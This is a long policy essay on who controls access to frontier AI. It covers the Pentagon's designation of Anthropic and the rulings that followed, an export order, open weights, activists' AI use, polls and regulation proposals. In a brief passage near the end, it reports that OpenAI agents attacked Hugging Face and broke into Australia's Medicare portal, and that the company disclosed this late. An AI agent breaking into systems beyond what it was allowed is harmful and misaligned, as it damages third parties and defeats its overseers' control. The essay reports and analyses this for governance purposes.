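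On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the clause. He said that if Anthropic refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply goods essential to national defence. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. The formal designation followed on 3 March, under two procurement laws.

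### Two courts and two definitions of risk

Because the Pentagon had used two laws, Anthropic had to sue in two courts. Judge Rita Lin in California suspended the government's actions on 26 March, 17 days after the company filed, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most points.

Lin's order rejects the Pentagon's reasons one by one. Under Secretary Emil Michael had warned in a four-page memo that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war. But the evidence showed that once the Pentagon has a copy of Claude, Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts, change the model or shut it down. The government then argued that Anthropic might sabotage a future version before delivering it, but conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its only remaining reason was distrust of Anthropic, which the memo attributed largely to the company's statements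 in the press. The day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying "I think we are very close here".

Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for protected speech and had denied it a hearing. She also found that the law in question concerned sabotage by an adversary and gave Hegseth no power to order private companies to boycott anyone. The Pentagon could still choose any supplier and did not have to buy Claude.

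The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the case under the other law and reached the opposite result. In April it declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court's reasoning, which weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing military technology during a war. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

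Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the ruling. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and the majority held that no bad motive is necessary. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version. The Pentagon could refuse to update, but the majority wrote that it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The judges saw no harm in the lack of advance notice, because Anthropic had been able to respond afterwards and had failed to change Hegseth's mind.

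Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The law lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", and she read "manipulate" as covering deceptive and subversive acts, not a contractor's open enforcement of its terms. Under a broader reading, she warned, the next supplier would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The rulings can coexist because the laws define risk differently, and the D.C. Circuit said it did not disagree with Lin's reading of the narrower law. They are much harder to reconcile on free speech, because Lin concluded that Anthropic's public criticism drove the government's actions, while the D.C. Circuit attributed the designation to Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term. Lin was also ruling on the February announcements by Trump and Hegseth, which contain the clearest evidence of anger at what the company had said.

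On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. Unless the court does so, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them, while Lin's ruling protects Anthropic from the wider boycott.

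### Who should set the limits on an army's AI

The Pentagon has a stronger democratic case than its officials' insults suggested. Voters elect the president, who commands the armed forces, and the legislators who decide what those forces may lawfully do, but they didn't elect Amodei. If only a few companies can build frontier models, and suppliers can add their own prohibitions, those companies' executives gain a say over national defence that voters can't remove. A citizen who trusts Anthropic's two limits might object to a supplier that refused to let its model help defend an ally.

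The limits also raise practical worries. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to a limit. An Anthropic executive later questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in an operation abroad, reportedly the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, though Amodei told the Pentagon the company had no objection. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty this creates for commanders. The majority's concern about new versions is a mild form of Cotra's fear that an army could come to depend on a model loyal to its maker.

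However, "lawful" is a weaker limit than it sounds when the executive interprets the law for itself, often in secret, and the law is older than the technology. Congress could close the gap, but until it does, a supplier that knows what its model can do may be the only outsider able to object. As AI takes over tasks from soldiers and analysts, more of their power to refuse orders may pass to whoever supplies the AI. Anthropic also refused openly, telling the Pentagon its terms and offering several times to help it move to another supplier.

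These two arguments conflict less than the dispute suggests. Lin and Anthropic both accepted that a government that dislikes a supplier's terms can go elsewhere. The democratic argument fully supports that choice, but it does not support barring a maker of army boots from using Claude for its accounts. The government's lawyers retreated from such a ban in court, where they said military contractors could still use Claude for other work, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

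A supplier's refusal is still a fragile check. Anthropic's limits existed only in a contract, and it had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see what the Pentagon did with the model. Competitors were also willing to take its place. Axios' *White House workshops plan to bring back Anthropic* reports that OpenAI and Google both accepted "all lawful purposes" for classified work, while saying that their agreements respect the same two limits. Anthropic's stand may have helped establish a norm if the agreements do respect those limits, but it achieved little if the limits are only an interpretation of "lawful". Outsiders can't tell which is the case because the work is secret.

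Refusing was also expensive. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue, and more than a hundred worried business customers contacted it. A start-up with one large government contract would probably have signed.

### Which checks did the work

| Check | June export order | Pentagon designation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasons | The letter gave no details of the danger, and Commerce published no criteria for its trusted partners | A four-page memo, which Anthropic saw only after it had sued |
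| Notice | A request to pause, then an order with immediate effect | A three-day ultimatum, then immediate effect and a chance to respond afterwards |
| Courts | A customer sued, and Commerce lifted the order a week later | Suspension in 17 days, a win after five and a half months, then a loss in the other court |
| Legislature | No part in the order, although the House had passed a bill on remote access | Committees received letters, which did not say what milder measures the Pentagon had considered |
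| Press | Bloomberg published the letter after four days | Wide coverage, which the Pentagon then cited as evidence of hostility |
| Negotiation | Ended the order in 18 days | Came close to a deal, then failed |

Negotiation probably brought Fable 5 back faster than a court would have, but it produced no ruling on whether Commerce had the power to issue the order, so the next company has no added protection. It worked partly because government agencies were eager to use Anthropic's Mythos, even while the Pentagon was calling the company a threat. A developer with nothing the government needs could not expect the same treatment.

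The courts were slower, but they made officials produce documents and answer questions. Otherwise, nobody outside the government would know that the Pentagon's case rested on four pages, or that their author still hoped for a contract. Publicity had mixed effects. AI Village's *On Fable and Export Controls* describes an open letter that security researchers issued within two days of the June order. Outside experts could test the government's legal theory only because Bloomberg had obtained the text. But in the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic's statements to the press became part of the case against it, which may lead other suppliers to complain in private.

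Congress was the weakest check in both disputes. It had written the laws that officials were stretching, and it could have clarified them or demanded that officials explain their decisions. Rozenshtein thinks Congress must now write a proper legal framework if the government intends to switch frontier models on and off.

Customers had the fewest rights. The June order took a tool away from millions of people without accusing them of wrongdoing, and neither Commerce nor Anthropic gave them a procedure for objecting.

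### One place to press

Commerce could remove Fable 5 with a single letter because Anthropic alone controls the model. Other companies resell it, but only with Anthropic's consent. If a government can make a developer obey, it can use every safeguard that lets the developer exclude criminals to exclude anyone it chooses.

With published weights, the state's options look different.

| What the state wants | With a closed model | With published weights |
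| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop all use tonight | One order to the developer | Impossible for copies that people have already saved |
| Stop most ordinary use | The same order | Orders to websites, cloud companies and businesses at home; hosts abroad may carry on |
| Cut off one group | An order to check identity | Little effect on anyone who can obtain a copy |
| Add a new restriction | Have the developer change its filters | Only new releases and hosted services change |
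| Use the model against the developer's wishes | A contract, or legal compulsion | Download it and ignore the licence |

Governments can still restrict a model after its weights are published. Most users of the largest open models depend on hosting companies, so a government might cut off most of those in its country by sending a dozen letters. Officials can also forbid businesses to use a model, as some reportedly considered doing with Chinese models in July, or restrict the chips needed to run it, as Commerce did in November. These measures work best against companies with something to lose and worst against spies and criminals. The government would also have a weaker legal basis for acting, because export rules exempt software that is already in wide circulation. According to the Harvard Law Review, Anthropic might plausibly have used this exemption even for Fable 5, and it applies much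 more clearly to a file that anyone can download. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that export controls cannot stop the spread of frontier AI at all.

A closed model gives the government a single company to pressure, which makes a justified order more effective but also makes an abusive one easier. If the June bypass had been what Sacks said it was, one letter would have ended the threat within hours. Nobody can stop a threat that way when it comes from an open model with serious hacking skills, such as GLM-5.3.

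The last row of the table is relevant to the Pentagon dispute. Had Claude's weights been public, the armed forces could have downloaded them and used the model for surveillance without asking anyone. Open weights protect users from a government that pressures the developer, but they take away the developer's power to refuse the government. Someone who values open models as a check on the state has to count that as a loss, though a small one if other suppliers would have allowed the surveillance anyway.

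The Pentagon's copies of Claude did not change, and Anthropic could neither monitor nor disable them, so the Pentagon already had much of the independence that a downloaded model provides, at least for the current version. But the majority argued that an army can't stay on an old version for long. Axios reported in the spring that the Pentagon was still using Claude but not receiving the latest updates. Whoever trains the next model keeps some power over everyone who will want it, and a government can still pressure that developer before release, when even an open model exists in only one place.

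## Field reports and surveys on who uses AI and who is trusted to control it

If wide access to AI helps people check power, some people should already be using models they control to expose or resist officials' actions. The fullest account of such attempts comes from the Human Rights Foundation (HRF), a non-profit that supports dissidents under authoritarian governments.

### What activists have built

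Until January 2026, the Human Rights Foundation (HRF) mostly studied how dictators use AI. It changed course when OpenClaw became popular, according to its *How AI Agents Are Empowering Human-Rights Defenders* (2026). OpenClaw is open-source software that turns a language model into a personal agent, which can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Users choose which company's model to connect. HRF and the company Finite then set up an "Agent Camp" to train activists in person. HRF says work that used to take weeks or months and cost at least $10,000 can now take minutes or hours and cost $10 to $100.

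In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, Gladstein says that HRF worked with dozens of leading activists in the past year, including Srdja Popovic from Serbia, Roya Mahboob from Afghanistan and Leopoldo Lopez from Venezuela. Activists have used AI agents, which they instruct in ordinary language, to make online museums for political prisoners, apps for the families of jailed dissidents, tools for organising protests more securely, and ways to communicate when the internet goes down.

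Movements need such things, but a list of apps doesn't show whether anyone got out of prison or any official reversed a decision. HRF also picks and trains the activists it writes about, and Human Rights Foundation's *HRF Announces Support for Projects Advancing AI for Individual Rights* describes its grants for this kind of work. Popovic helped lead the movement that brought down Slobodan Milošević in 2000, so he would probably be effective even without an agent. The successes also don't show how much of the benefit came from open weights rather than from AI in general. HRF's system lets activists use either a private model or a frontier model from OpenAI or Anthropic, and HRF didn't report in its July account how many chose each.

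HRDAG's *Human Rights Organizations Launch Technology Freedom Cooperative to Protect Critical Data* (2026) announces that five groups, including Data Cívica and the Invisible Institute, will share backup systems and local AI hardware for organisations that document state violence. The project is a small example of pooled compute, and it would keep witness evidence away from large technology companies. It is too new to have results.

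*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late September poll of 2,140 US adults by AP-NORC, a research centre. Before the midterm elections, 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, and 10% had used or planned to use it to decide how to vote. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that about a quarter of American adults use chatbots every day, although a majority expect AI to put their personal information at risk.

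### The safest tools are the weakest

HRF's advice to activists, in Human Rights Foundation's *AI for Individual Rights*, amounts to a ladder of four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who can read the prompts | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A company's own service, such as ChatGPT | The company, and anyone who can compel or hack it | Usually requires an account and a bank card |
| The same models through a proxy, which mixes many users' questions | The company, though it can't easily tell who sent them | A question's contents may identify the person asking |
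| An open-weight model on an encrypted cloud server | Only the user, if the encryption works | The cloud provider can still end the service |
| An open-weight model on the user's own device | Only the user | Much less capable |

Personal agents, the tool that impressed HRF most, fit badly into this scheme. Gladstein concedes that models small enough for a phone are too weak to run them. In its toolkit, HRF warns that agents "are not privacy tools" and tells activists not to give them passwords, private files or anything sensitive. It recommends running them on an old laptop that holds nothing important.

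Since May, HRF and Finite have offered the third arrangement, in which the server's operator can't read what passes through it. HRF also says that the newest frontier models don't necessarily make agents much better and that current open models are all an activist needs. If that is right, activists lose little by using open models that are a few months behind the frontier, though they still depend on someone else's servers.

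### How often governments ask for chats

Activists fear government demands for user data, and AI companies publish counts of these demands. The companies count requests for content, such as prompts and answers, separately from requests for details such as a user's name and email address. The table combines OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* for late 2024, the same report a year later, the latest counts from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, and Anthropic's *Government Requests Report*.

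| | OpenAI, July–Dec 2024 | OpenAI, July–Dec 2025 | OpenAI, Jan–June 2026 | Anthropic, July–Dec 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Requests for content | 13 | 75 | 146 | 2 |
| Company disclosed data | 10 | 62 | Not given | 2 |
| Requests for other details | 57 | 224 | 620 | 20 |
| Company disclosed data | 43 | 146 | Not given | 7 |

Government requests to OpenAI for user content grew elevenfold in a year and a half. They are still rare, since the disclosures in late 2025 covered 84 accounts out of hundreds of millions, but that low rate is little comfort to a dissident whose government is looking for her. Governments can also request more data than before, because Anthropic now keeps all traffic on its strongest models for 30 days.

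Gladstein says big AI companies comply with government requests in order to stay in business in some countries. OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026) promises to disclose data only in an emergency or under valid legal process consistent with international human rights norms. The companies' counts of government requests don't show whether the promise holds in autocracies, because neither OpenAI's latest figures nor Anthropic's are broken down by government. The counts also leave out access by hackers and rogue employees. Anthropic reports American national security demands separately, a year late and only as a range, which for 2024 was 0 to 99. The reports confirm that companies hand over conversations, but they don't show that this has exposed any dissident.

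### What governments do with the same tools

The best-known case of a state adapting an open-weight model is ChatBIT, a tool for answering military questions. Reuters reported in 2024 that a group including researchers from the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science had built it on an early version of Meta's Llama. The researchers did not say in their paper whether the army had put the tool into service, and Meta dismissed that version of Llama as outdated.

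In February 2025, OpenAI banned users who had asked ChatGPT to help debug a program for monitoring social media. The users' documents described it as a way to send Chinese security services reports on protests in the West, and it appeared to run on Llama. OpenAI found the program only because the users brought its code to a closed model, and Meta had no logs of what they did with their copy of Llama.

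States also use closed models. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT refused to help a person linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. The same person also asked it to edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations, and OpenAI concluded from these reports that police were running a large and sustained effort to suppress dissent. The police were exposed in both cases because OpenAI could see its users' work, an ability that Gladstein regards as a danger to activists.

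Much state surveillance may not need open-weight language models, which can be downloaded. The Human Rights Foundation (HRF)'s newsletters mention a Chinese university that reportedly spent $4.6 million on classroom cameras that flag politically sensitive speech, and cite a report that eleven African countries have spent more than $2 billion on Chinese-built surveillance systems. HRF does not say that any of these systems use open-weight models. If they don't, restricting such models would have done little to prevent this surveillance.

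The African purchases also show how vulnerable people can be in countries that buy advanced AI without producing it. A foreign supplier answers to its own country's laws, and its limits may protect only that country's citizens. Anthropic's limit on mass surveillance, for example, covers Americans but not Zambians. In 2019 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Huawei technicians had helped officials in Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents, which Huawei denied. If such a country used an open-weight model, no foreign company could shut it off, but the country's police could also use it in ways a foreign company might have refused to allow.

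### Political censorship inside open models

Activists who choose open weights will often end up using a Chinese model. CAISI's 2025 comparison found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. These errors matter more to a Hong Kong journalist than to someone building a website.

People who have their own copy of a model can partly undo its censorship. In early 2025 the search company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions about Chinese politics that the original avoided, and published the result. A user of DeepSeek's own app could not have done that. But a slanted summary of a protest is harder to spot than a refusal, so retraining works most reliably on censorship that users already know about. It also takes money and skill that few activist groups have.

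### Whom people trust with advanced AI

Americans disagree about who should control AI, and their answers depend heavily on the options they are given. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) offered respondents governments, companies and partnerships. The Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) included scientific bodies, as did *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), a poll for the technology think tank ITIF. AP-NORC asked only about political parties.

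| Survey of US adults | Question | Answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sargent and colleagues, 2,000 people, March–April 2025 | Whom would you "trust most to manage and operate" increasingly capable AI? | "None of the above" came first. Of those who chose an option, more than half picked a multinational or public-private partnership |
| Future of Life Institute, 2,000 people, September–October 2025 | Who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI? | International scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations led. AI companies came fourth |
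| ITIF, 1,976 people, 25 February 2026 | Whom do you trust on AI decisions? | An independent review board 22%, the military 14%, AI companies 14%, not sure 25% |
| Labow, 2,140 people, 24–28 September 2026 | Which party would handle AI better? | Neither 39%, Democrats 23%, Republicans 21% |

Independent experts rate well on trust when surveys list them as an option. *AI Governance*, from the AI policy non-profit Fathom, also found that respondents trusted independent experts and non-profits more than they trusted companies, federal agencies or elected officials. This answer is easy to give, though, because respondents don't have to say who would appoint the experts or overrule them.

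Sargent and colleagues count people who chose "none of the above" as having no opinion. Some of them may instead have distrusted everyone on the list, and the survey responses don't show which. Answers also vary with knowledge of AI. In the Future of Life Institute survey, the 15% who knew least about what AI can do put the companies first.

Trust also varies by country. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which draws on surveys from more than 30 countries, finds that South-East Asians trust their own governments most to regulate AI, while North Americans and Europeans are more sceptical. This suggests that people in countries without frontier developers do not always want protection from their own state, although respondents in some of those countries may hesitate to criticise it. The Media Line's *Global Survey Shows Wide Gaps in Public Trust Toward AI Regulation* describes a 25-country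 survey in which about half of respondents trusted the EU to manage AI responsibly, and fewer trusted the US or China, the two countries that lead in AI.

### Support for restrictions, and what the questions leave out

Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a July survey of 1,690 American adults, found that 80% favoured giving the federal government power to block a risky AI system. Only 9% thought industry-drafted rules were mainly meant to protect the public.

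Many survey respondents also want limits on the government. In ITIF's poll, taken during the Pentagon dispute, 53% said companies should be allowed to restrict uses such as domestic surveillance, while 29% said companies should have to give the military full access. More than half had heard little or nothing about the dispute, so these opinions could change easily. FIRE (2026), a free-speech group, found in January that 72% worried that laws on AI-generated content could be used to suppress criticism of elected officials. All these views are consistent if people want companies and governments to be able to refuse each other.

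Export controls are popular too. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June, just before the order against Fable 5. In its *AI Toplines* (2026), 64% supported limiting the sharing of AI software and hardware with adversary nations, including 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats. When asked to choose a priority, 71% chose keeping powerful AI from "America's enemies" and maintaining the country's advantage, while 17% chose giving developers "the freedom to innovate" and bring benefits to the public.

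That second question doesn't test the argument for distribution. Respondents chose between denying enemies AI and giving developers freedom, with no mention of citizens holding their own copies or of power concentrating in a few companies. The AI Policy Institute's 2023 poll, reported in *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models*, came closer, but it predates the strong open models and the access disputes of 2026.

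Small changes in wording substantially change how much support surveys find. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that support for federal oversight in the June survey ranged from 59% to 78% across eight versions of the question. Support was lowest when the question proposed government testing of models and warned of too much government influence over companies, and highest when the only alternative was no regulation. Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* reports that support for international cooperation in Fathom's survey fell from 47% to 34% when the question explicitly mentioned a loss of US control. AP-NORC's figures are a better guide to the whole population than the AI Policy Institute's, because AP-NORC draws its panel by random sampling, while the institute recruited from online panels that people volunteer to join.

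Fathom's questions come closest to asking about distributed ownership. When made to choose, respondents preferred sharing decisions to leaving them to companies by 53% to 35%, and public AI infrastructure to private by 50% to 37%. The first choice corresponds roughly to distributing votes and the second to distributing compute. But support for wider access was shallow, and respondents ranked it well below safety checks and holding companies responsible.

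### A trial that could test the argument

None of these activists' accounts, company reports or polls measures whether wider access to AI makes officials more accountable, but a randomised trial could. Researchers would recruit local newspapers, tenants' unions and watchdog groups, and train all of them to request and read public records. They would then randomly assign each organisation to receive a subscription to a hosted model, an open model on shared hardware that the organisations control, or no AI from the researchers. After a year, assessors who didn't know which organisation had which tool would count how often public bodies released withheld records, corrected errors or reversed decisions.

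Suppose 20% of groups would achieve such a result without the extra AI and 35% with it. The trial would need about 135 groups in each set, or roughly 400 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of evidence. That is ambitious but feasible for a large foundation. Showing that an open model helps more than a hosted one would be much harder. If 35% of groups succeeded with the hosted model and 40% with the open one, each of those two sets would need nearly 1,500 groups.

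The trial would have to take place in a democracy, because elsewhere a list of which dissidents had received which tools would endanger them. It should also assign whole towns rather than single groups to each set. A records office that suddenly receives ten times as many requests may answer all of them more slowly, and a trial that gave AI to only one newspaper in each town would miss the slowdown.

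## Proposals that would limit both developers and governments

Congress may have to act before anyone has run such a trial. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Democrats take control of both houses in January and that their Senate leaders promise to make AI a priority. They could start from four kinds of proposal: rules for whoever controls access, divided control of developers, guaranteed access for people who check power, and shared ownership. Many of these would limit companies by giving the government more power, or limit the government by giving companies more, so it matters how each would affect both.

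### Testing AI models like aircraft

In June, Amodei proposed regulating frontier models roughly as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft. A qualified outsider would test each model, and the government could block or reverse a release that failed. Amodei would confine this power to four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The legislative framework that Anthropic (2026) published alongside the essay gives a procedure:

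1. The law covers developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, and which either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.
2. The developer tests its models for the four risks and publishes the results, with a broader risk report at least every six months.
3. An independent evaluator examines the most capable models and the unredacted report, then publishes its own assessment.
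4. A government agency looks for four violations: missing reports, an unqualified or conflicted evaluator, an evaluator without enough time or access, or a finding that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards.
5. If the agency finds a violation, it asks a court to fine the developer, stop it from deploying more models or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

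Anthropic is firmer about the first three steps than about the last two, which it offers as options. The options also include limits on the agency, which could not act on its own opinion of how dangerous a model is and would have to hold equally capable models to the same standard. A developer could challenge a penalty in a fast-track court review. These limits would make it hard to use the law to punish a company for disagreeing with the Pentagon.

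They would also make the evaluator very powerful, and developers would look for a lenient one. Anthropic suggests rating evaluators, paying them from a common fund, and assigning them at random in high-stakes cases. Aviation shows why an evaluator's independence matters. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and one of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and another in 2019, killing 346 people in total.

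The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises another framework, under which CAISI, the government's testing centre, would have to evaluate each frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a release, and it would need enough staff to meet its deadlines, because developers could otherwise go ahead without waiting for its evaluation. The paper suggests that, with only about five frontier developers, government-run assessment could be faster than creating a private industry of assessors. But the government also buys these models, so it would be testing products it wanted to use.

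California, New York and Illinois have passed transparency laws, the mildest part of this approach, with Anthropic's support. No American law yet lets an agency ask a court to block a frontier model on these grounds. Such a law would strengthen both expert scrutiny of developers and judicial scrutiny of the government.

### The November plan and the charge of regulatory capture

Testing before release does not address the risks of a model that a company uses only internally. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes rules that also cover training and internal use. Developers would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and evaluators with roughly the same access as employees would work inside each company. The government could block training and internal use as well as releases. The proposal would also limit how fast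 capabilities advance across the industry and require a waiting period before a much stronger model could help build its successor.

Stanton reports that Anthropic already waits 14 days after training each model and has postponed training its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment work. If a thorough outside check took a hypothetical 60 days, a new model released from the wait after 14 days could work on its successor for 46 days before the check was finished.

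The November plan weakens one of June's protections against the government. Its tests would cover biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and "other key national security risks". Officials could fit almost anything into the last category, including the fears behind the June export order. Amodei still wants a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent secret or arbitrary decisions, but that process would protect companies much less if the law doesn't define what the government has to prove.

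Axios reported in December that David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry, or its leading companies, controls the rules meant to restrain it. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), Sacks made a more specific objection in October, writing that a bill drafted by Anthropic, with a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

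Sacks is right that 10²⁵ operations is no longer a large amount of computation. A chip that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second would need about 7 million hours, which would cost $14 million at $2 an hour. A well-funded start-up can afford that. But the June framework applies only to developers that also have large revenue or research spending, which would exempt nearly all start-ups. So whether his complaint holds depends on whether the bill keeps that condition.

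The broader charge is harder to answer, because Anthropic would help write rules that it is already well prepared to meet, and its staff know more about the subject than most legislators do. Congress could best guard against this by choosing the thresholds and evaluators without relying on Anthropic's draft. Sacks's alternative is for Anthropic to act alone. In September he told the company to slow down if it wanted to and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission", according to Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*. But if one company slows down alone, its competitors may overtake it, and an agreement among them to slow down could break antitrust law. Saunders notes that Congress already had an antitrust bill of the kind the labs wanted, while House leaders scheduled a vote on data centres' power costs.

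President Trump could veto any of these proposals, and Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to override him. Amodei's proposals have also met with a chilly reception outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026).

### What the White House has accepted

The executive order of 2 June introduced voluntary reviews of frontier models. Amodei welcomed it as a step towards a greater government role but wanted testing to be compulsory, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The order also did little to restrain the government. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export law to cut off access to Fable 5, and Anthropic got no hearing under the voluntary system.

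On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of several AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. Mascellino (2026) counts six companies in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The commitment sets out four layers of controls, including internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight, and leaves room for later federal legislation, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

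Each company would hire an outside auditor, who would report to an independent committee. According to *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, explained that this committee is the company's own board. No public authority would receive the reports or be able to penalise a company that breaks its commitments. House Speaker Mike Johnson mentioned "consequences" without saying what they would be. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

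Recent events suggest that reports to management are not enough. According to a *New York Times* investigation that Görgen cites, OpenAI employees warned managers about poor monitoring months before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face, but were told that tests had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. In August, OpenAI learned that an agent had broken into Australia's Medicare portal, but it didn't tell the Australian government until 10 September, through a public mailbox.

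Anthropic's framework would require developers to report critical safety incidents to the agency within 15 days, but the Medicare breach might not have counted. The framework's definition covers loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and other incidents only if they involve something like stolen weights, catastrophic harm or a model that deceives its developer in a seriously dangerous way. A reporting law meant to catch early warnings would need a broader definition.

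OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are also planning their own standards body, which they hope to launch by early 2027. It could write technical rules faster than Congress. But the industry would be policing itself, a problem Karpf raised about Amodei's September essay.

### Criteria and appeals for users

The June framework would let a developer challenge the government, but it gives no similar right to customers cut off by either one. A fuller law would require published access criteria, written reasons for a refusal, and an appeal to someone outside the organisation that made the decision.

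Anthropic's October programme for security workers already has detailed criteria. The EU's Digital Services Act offers a precedent for outside appeals by letting people suspended from a social media platform take the dispute to a certified independent body. That body's decisions don't bind the platform, so an AI version would need stronger powers to protect users who depend on a model for their work. Developers would object to the cost, and governments would object to giving reasons that might reveal intelligence.

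Toh and Jain propose criteria for a whole system of access. Models for learning would be open to everyone, even anonymously. Models for research and business would require more identification as they became more capable. Only vetted organisations could use frontier models, and nobody could download their weights. A regulator would score each model on capability (C), autonomy (A), the consequences of its use (D), and its purpose and safety record (S). Each score is a tier from 1 to 3, and the highest one decides:

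T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S).

For example, a chemistry tutor might score 1 for capability, consequences and purpose, but 3 for autonomy because it can run laboratory equipment unsupervised for days. It would be in tier 3, and calling it educational would not change that. This rule is simple and hard to game, but it treats a model with one high score the same as a model with four.

The system would make gatekeepers more predictable and give auditors access. But it includes no way for users to appeal when a regulator or developer denies them access. Toh and Jain concede that restricting frontier models concentrates capability in fewer hands. Their proposed ban on downloadable frontier weights would also need Chinese cooperation, since Chinese companies publish the strongest open models.

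### Who inside a company can say no

Outside rules work better if somebody inside the company can also stop its leaders. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is one attempt to provide that check. Under the design Anthropic described in 2023, trustees with no financial stake in the company hold a special class of shares that lets them elect a growing part of the board and eventually a majority. This gives the trustees real power because a board can replace a chief executive.

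The Trust also has clear limits. The trustees choose their successors, so the public has no vote, and a large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust without the trustees' consent. The Trust elects directors but does not run Anthropic, and the trustees would learn of a secret change to a model's training only if somebody told them. The Trust has no power over a government that pressures the company.

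People with formal authority may also be unable to enforce their decisions. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's controlling non-profit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days. Amodei wants companies to explore structures that go further than the Trust.

Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that different groups hold the ability to build AI, the ability to check it, and the authority to stop it, and that nothing connects them. They propose that each developer publicly answer three questions: who inside the organization can refuse approval, and who is accountable for granting it; who outside checks the decision, and what they can do if they disagree; and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it. An adequate answer names a person and a date, gives a number that others can measure, and describes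 a stopping mechanism that someone has used or tested.

For the third question, the proposal is that developers publish how long they take to build a system and how long it takes to check one. Suppose a company finishes a model every 60 days and its supervisor needs 90 days to check each one. After a year, the company will have built six models and the supervisor will have checked four. After two years, four models will be waiting. This gap would be a visible warning, well before an accident, to hire more evaluators or slow development.

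The first step, publication, is easy enough for one company to take next week. A company could comply by announcing that its chief executive makes every decision and no outsider can intervene, but customers and legislators would at least know that. The next steps would be a contract that gives an outside supervisor the power to stop a system, then a law that makes the arrangement last. The questions of who decides and who can intervene apply to governments too. In June, no outsider could have stopped Commerce's order on the evening it took effect.

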